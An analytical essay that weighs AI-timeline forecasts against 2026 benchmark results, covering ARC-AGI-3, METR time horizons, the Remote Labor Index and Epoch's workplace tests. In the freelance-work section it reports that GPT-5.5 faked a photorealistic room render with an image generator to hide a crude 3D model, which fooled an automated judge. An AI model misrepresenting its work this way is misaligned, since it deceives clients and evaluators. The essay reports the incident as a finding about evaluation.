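Critics of the wide range also made testable predictions, and some failed. Kokotajlo's scenario put superintelligent AGI in the third quarter of 2026, which has passed without it. He had described the scenario as a thought experiment and put his median about a year later, so this is only weak evidence against him. The middle stages also seem to have run late. Wiblin says programmers began giving agents substantial projects in late 2025, roughly a year after the scenario had a general assistant arriving.

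Cotra had expected that by the end of 2024 there would be a product that could book flights, reserve tables and do simple shopping well enough for her to use it. None appeared, which she counted as evidence for a longer timeline. Kokotajlo didn't, because he had never expected useful assistants that early. In 2021 he forecast that they would arrive in 2026, and he thought superintelligence would follow a year or two later.

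In early 2025, Kokotajlo predicted more specifically that by the end of that year AI would probably do extremely well on METR's tests of machine-learning research and write research papers by itself. The papers would often contain bugs and almost always be banal, and no AI company would trust such a system with its chips. He thought AI might do the work reliably about two years later.

### Unfamiliar games

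ARC-AGI-3 is probably the published benchmark closest to the game tests. It gives a model small interactive puzzle games that it hasn't seen before, all of which people can solve. According to ARC Prize, the foundation that runs it, Claude Opus 4.6 had the best score in March 2026, at 0.50%. Claude Opus 5 reached 30.16% in July, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra reached 62.7% on September 3.

Astra also scored 99.9% on the same day with a different harness, the software that connects a model to the games. The 62.7% is the right figure for comparing models because it comes from ARC Prize's standard harness, which treats every developer's model alike. The 99.9% comes from a version with features OpenAI designed to manage which information the model can see as it plays. The same model got both scores, so the 37-point gain required no extra training compute. The software around the model, rather than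 a missing skill, was evidently responsible for part of the lower score.

At fivefold growth a year, training compute grows by about 0.3 OOM between March and September. Besiroglu counted one unlock per three OOMs, so if learning unfamiliar games is an unlock, his rate gives a 10% chance of one arriving in those six months. That overstates the surprise, because people noticed this period only after something happened in it. The skill may also have been improving for years at levels too low for the test to detect.

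The 0.3 OOM figure comes from an industry trend, because the developers haven't disclosed how much compute they used to train these models. The first and last scores also belong to models from different companies. If Astra took ten times as much compute as Opus 4.6, the chance rises to 28%, but the skill would still have arrived within about one OOM.

Defenders can reply that developers probably trained their models on similar games once the test was public. That would make the result much weaker evidence of transfer, which is what Erdil and Cotra had asked to see. It would matter less for the compute requirement, because a skill that developers can add within six months, by any method, doesn't need many more orders of magnitude of compute. But if they have to add each skill separately, the total compute needed still depends on how many skills are missing and how hard it is to get training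 data for them.

The games are also small. A commercial game can take dozens of hours and often requires quick reactions, and Besiroglu asked for one played to the end. No published result seems to fully meet his test. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, from July 2026, lists playtesting a real-time game among the tasks AI agents still could not do. A model that finished Pokémon Red would pass only the easier part of Erdil's test, since many walkthroughs of that game are online.

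ARC-AGI-3 therefore supports the critics on one skill, since learning new games turned out to need little extra compute. It also gives the defenders some support, because models gained that skill without the other missing ones. If one amount of compute produced all the missing skills together, a model that can learn new games should also be close to doing most remote jobs.

### Longer tasks

METR's time horizons are the obvious candidate for a rapid trend in agency. In early 2025, a comment on the 2023 dialogue put the horizon at 40 minutes and its doubling time at about 200 days. At that rate, the horizon would have taken two and a half years to reach 16 hours, but Claude Mythos Preview reached at least that length by the spring of 2026, little more than a year later. METR's current tasks can't measure horizons beyond 16 hours, so nobody can tell from them how far the trend has continued.

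In the earlier fit, task length increased fivefold per OOM of compute, so going from 40 minutes to 16 hours should have taken two OOMs. At the trend rate, compute would have grown by a little less than one OOM over that period. The rest of the gain presumably came from better algorithms and reinforcement learning, although the models' actual compute is unknown. This lowers the estimated amount of extra physical compute needed to reach year-long software tasks.

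It is unclear whether this should satisfy Erdil. He had already dismissed success at StarCraft as agency in one narrow environment, and most of METR's tasks involve software. OpenAI's figures also suggest that working alone for hours is harder in practice than in METR's tests. In September 2026, the company reported that people had to step in during more than half of the successful agent tasks that lasted four to eight hours, well within the 16-hour horizon.

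Barnett told Erdil that the most important obstacle was probably that models lose track of what they are doing over a few hours. Erdil agreed that fixing this could easily be worth trillions of dollars a year. Models can now finish some 16-hour tasks, but annual AI revenue is nowhere near trillions. Businesses may be slow to adopt what works, but it is at least as likely that staying on course in a self-contained software task is easier than keeping track of a job, with its history, colleagues and changing priorities.

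### Paid freelance work

The Remote Labor Index comes closer to a benchmark Erdil might trust, because people judge finished work of a kind that clients pay for. Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* (2025) describes 240 projects from 358 freelancers, in fields such as architecture, video, audio and data analysis. The median project took a professional 11.5 hours and cost $200. An AI agent gets the client's brief and files, and its score is the share of projects in which human evaluators judge its work to be at least as good as the professional's.

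| When | Best system | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Launch, 2025 | Best agent tested | 2.5% |
| July 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 41.3% |

The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* reports that evaluators had tested Fable 5 on only 218 of the projects when the US government restricted access to the model. Its July score of 16.1% is based on those projects, and would still have been 14.6% if the model had failed all the others.

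The November figure needs more caution because it comes from Anthropic's own comparisons, which Hinchcliffe (2026) cites in *The Looming Labor Cliff*. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 21.3% in those comparisons and GPT-6 Astra scored 20.8%. Without the company's claim for its newest model, the frontier would be around 21%, still more than eight times the score at launch.

Some of the increase came from better test conditions. For the July results, the Center for AI Safety gave agents a full desktop with more than 30 professional programs and up to 24 hours per project. It also added a second agent to criticize the first agent's work, which the first agent then revised. The budget was $50 per project for most models and $150 for Fable 5. With these changes, the test measures the models' abilities more accurately, but the results are harder to compare with the launch score.

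The human evaluators were essential. The Center for AI Safety built an automated judge and adjusted it to match human ratings of earlier models, but it accepted 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while people accepted 6.3%. On one architecture project, GPT-5.5 used an image generator to fake a photorealistic view of a room, while its actual 3D model was crude. To catch this, a judge has to open and inspect the 3D file, which is the kind of computer work that agents still do badly. Developers who use automated judges to train models for such work will presumably have the same problem.

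The scores allow a rough extrapolation of the compute needed for this kind of work. The rise from 2.5% to 41.3% took about a year and multiplied the odds of success by 27. Another factor of 27 would bring the score to 95%. Compute on trend grows by 0.7 OOM in a year, so if the pattern held, the second increase would take another 0.7 OOM, assuming algorithms kept improving at the same rate. Algorithms improved by perhaps 3x to 16x over that year, so with algorithms held fixed, the second increase would take 1.2 to 1.9 OOMs more compute. If one of 2026's largest models used 1.3e27 FLOP, as guessed, the requirement would be between 2e28 and 1e29 FLOP.

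Neither the Center for AI Safety nor Hinchcliffe makes this calculation, and it is probably too optimistic, because the last projects on a benchmark tend to be the hardest and some of the past gain came from better test conditions. With the more cautious score of 21%, the same method gives 2.2 to 3.5 OOMs, or 2e29 to 4e30 FLOP. But all these figures are far below 1e34, which makes it hard to argue that freelance projects of this type need anywhere near as much compute as evolution.

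The argument for a high requirement then has to rest on work that the index leaves out. Scale Labs excluded projects that involved direct contact with the client or needed long-term evaluation, so the agents it tests never have to deal with a client who changes their mind or find out months later that a design didn't sell. Defenders of the wide range say that adapting to such events is one of the main skills AI lacks.

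The index also raises doubts about using task length to measure the remaining gap. The Center for AI Safety found that models did no worse on projects that had taken people longer. Models finished some long coding and digital-art jobs in minutes but couldn't transcribe music, which a skilled person does quickly. METR's measure works for software because longer programming tasks are usually harder for AI. But a model that can do 2,000-hour software projects might still fail at a ten-minute task in another kind of remote work.

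### Work inside an organization

Epoch AI has tested whether models could do its own staff's jobs. In February 2026, its researcher Anson Ho tried AI on his tasks. It failed all of them, although he expected that to change by the end of the decade. The group then assembled a larger set of its regular work, including graphic design and planning research projects. Models had to gather the context themselves and meet the standards Epoch AI sets for its employees.

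*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that work by Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra satisfied an average of 65% of the grading checklist. This doesn't mean that the models finished two-thirds of the tasks. In November, for *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models, including the two at the top of Epoch AI's capability index, and none met the standard for an employee.

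The two results are consistent if work is good only when nearly everything in it is right. If a task has ten requirements and a model meets each one 65% of the time, independently, it meets all ten about 1% of the time. To meet all ten half the time, it would need to meet each one 93% of the time. Real requirements aren't independent, but the example shows why a model can look two-thirds of the way to doing a job and still be unable to do it. The model could also be close to being able to do it, since a moderate improvement on each requirement would greatly increase the number of tasks it completes.

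Other tests of practical work show a similar gap. The full-completion rate on OSWorld 2.0, a benchmark of computer use, was only 20.6% at launch. Wiblin describes a real café and shop where AI managers handle staff, suppliers and government paperwork. The café and shop are closer to Besiroglu's idea of acting over a long period outside software, but they are small, unusual experiments that don't yield a trend to extrapolate.

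Research is another weak point. In July 2026, Kirgis and colleagues tested agents on questions from unpublished machine-learning papers. Agents using Claude Opus 4.8 did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected the results in both cases. A repeat of one case with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had a similar result. Two cases are a very small sample, but the outcome resembles Kokotajlo's prediction of an AI that can carry out research by itself but produces little of value. He expected that stage by the end of 2025, so he may have been right about the order of events but somewhat early.

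These failures are weak evidence about whether the requirement is 1e29 FLOP or 1e39, because models would fall short of an employee in either case. The speed of improvement is more informative. If the year's results are half as probable when the requirement is above 1e34 as when it is below 1e30, and three-quarters as probable in between, the defenders' probability rises from 31% to 42% for a requirement below 1e30, rises from 30% to 31% for the middle range, and falls from 39% to 27% for a requirement above 1e34. The two-to-one ratio is a guess, kept low because developers may have trained for some of these tests and none of them covers a whole job.

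### How the forecasters have revised their dates

Kokotajlo's four-year estimate from 2023 pointed to 2027, and in early 2025 his median for AGI was still 2027. FutureSearch reports that he moved his dates later during 2025 and then earlier again in early 2026, and attributes the second change to rapid progress at Anthropic. AI Futures Project puts his latest median for an automated coder at mid-2028. That is later than the date he once gave for replacing remote workers, a harder milestone, so by his later judgment his 2023 forecast was too early.

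Cotra moved closer to Kokotajlo. In early 2025, she said her timeline was about the same as Ryan Greenblatt's, which he had placed midway between her 2023 view and Kokotajlo's. Greenblatt meant the geometric mean of her 13 years and Kokotajlo's 4, which is about seven. She had shortened her timeline because agents were progressing quickly on benchmarks, and she said she would have agreed with Kokotajlo completely if useful personal assistants had also arrived on schedule.

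She also said that she now deferred heavily to Greenblatt and others who work with the newest agents every day. The shorter timeline he later published for Redwood Research may therefore affect her forecast too, although he called his own guesses pretty unstable.

Erdil's 2023 forecast included some intermediate steps that came much sooner than he expected. He had guessed that AI might win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, in five years, and that a leading AI company might earn $30 billion a year in ten. By early 2025, one commenter expected the medal within the year and the revenue around 2026. Erdil conceded he had been too pessimistic about both, but considered only the revenue a good reason to change his date.

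Erdil moved his median from 40 years to 30. He said he saw no reason to cut his timeline by a factor of two or three, because progress in agency, long-term coherence and carrying out plans was still "on trend". In April 2025 he published a later revision, to about 20 years. Both revisions came before the game and freelance results of 2026.

Besiroglu moved to later dates for a time, and FutureSearch names him as an exception among forecasters, who mostly moved to earlier ones between 2023 and 2025. OpenAI is still well short of his other test, revenue of $500 billion a year. Erdil expected its revenue to be about $12 billion in 2025, and even if that tripled every year, it wouldn't pass $500 billion until 2029.

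Neither Erdil nor Besiroglu seems to have published a new date in response to ARC-AGI-3 or the Remote Labor Index. By the standards they set in 2025, they could reasonably move their dates moderately earlier and still hold their position. The freelance scores have risen rapidly on realistic work, which is close to what Erdil asked for, though they cover about a year and the newest figure comes from the developer. Besiroglu's test, whether a model can play an unfamiliar commercial game to the end, is still open. Kokotajlo's prediction of reliable AI research can be checked around the end of 2027.
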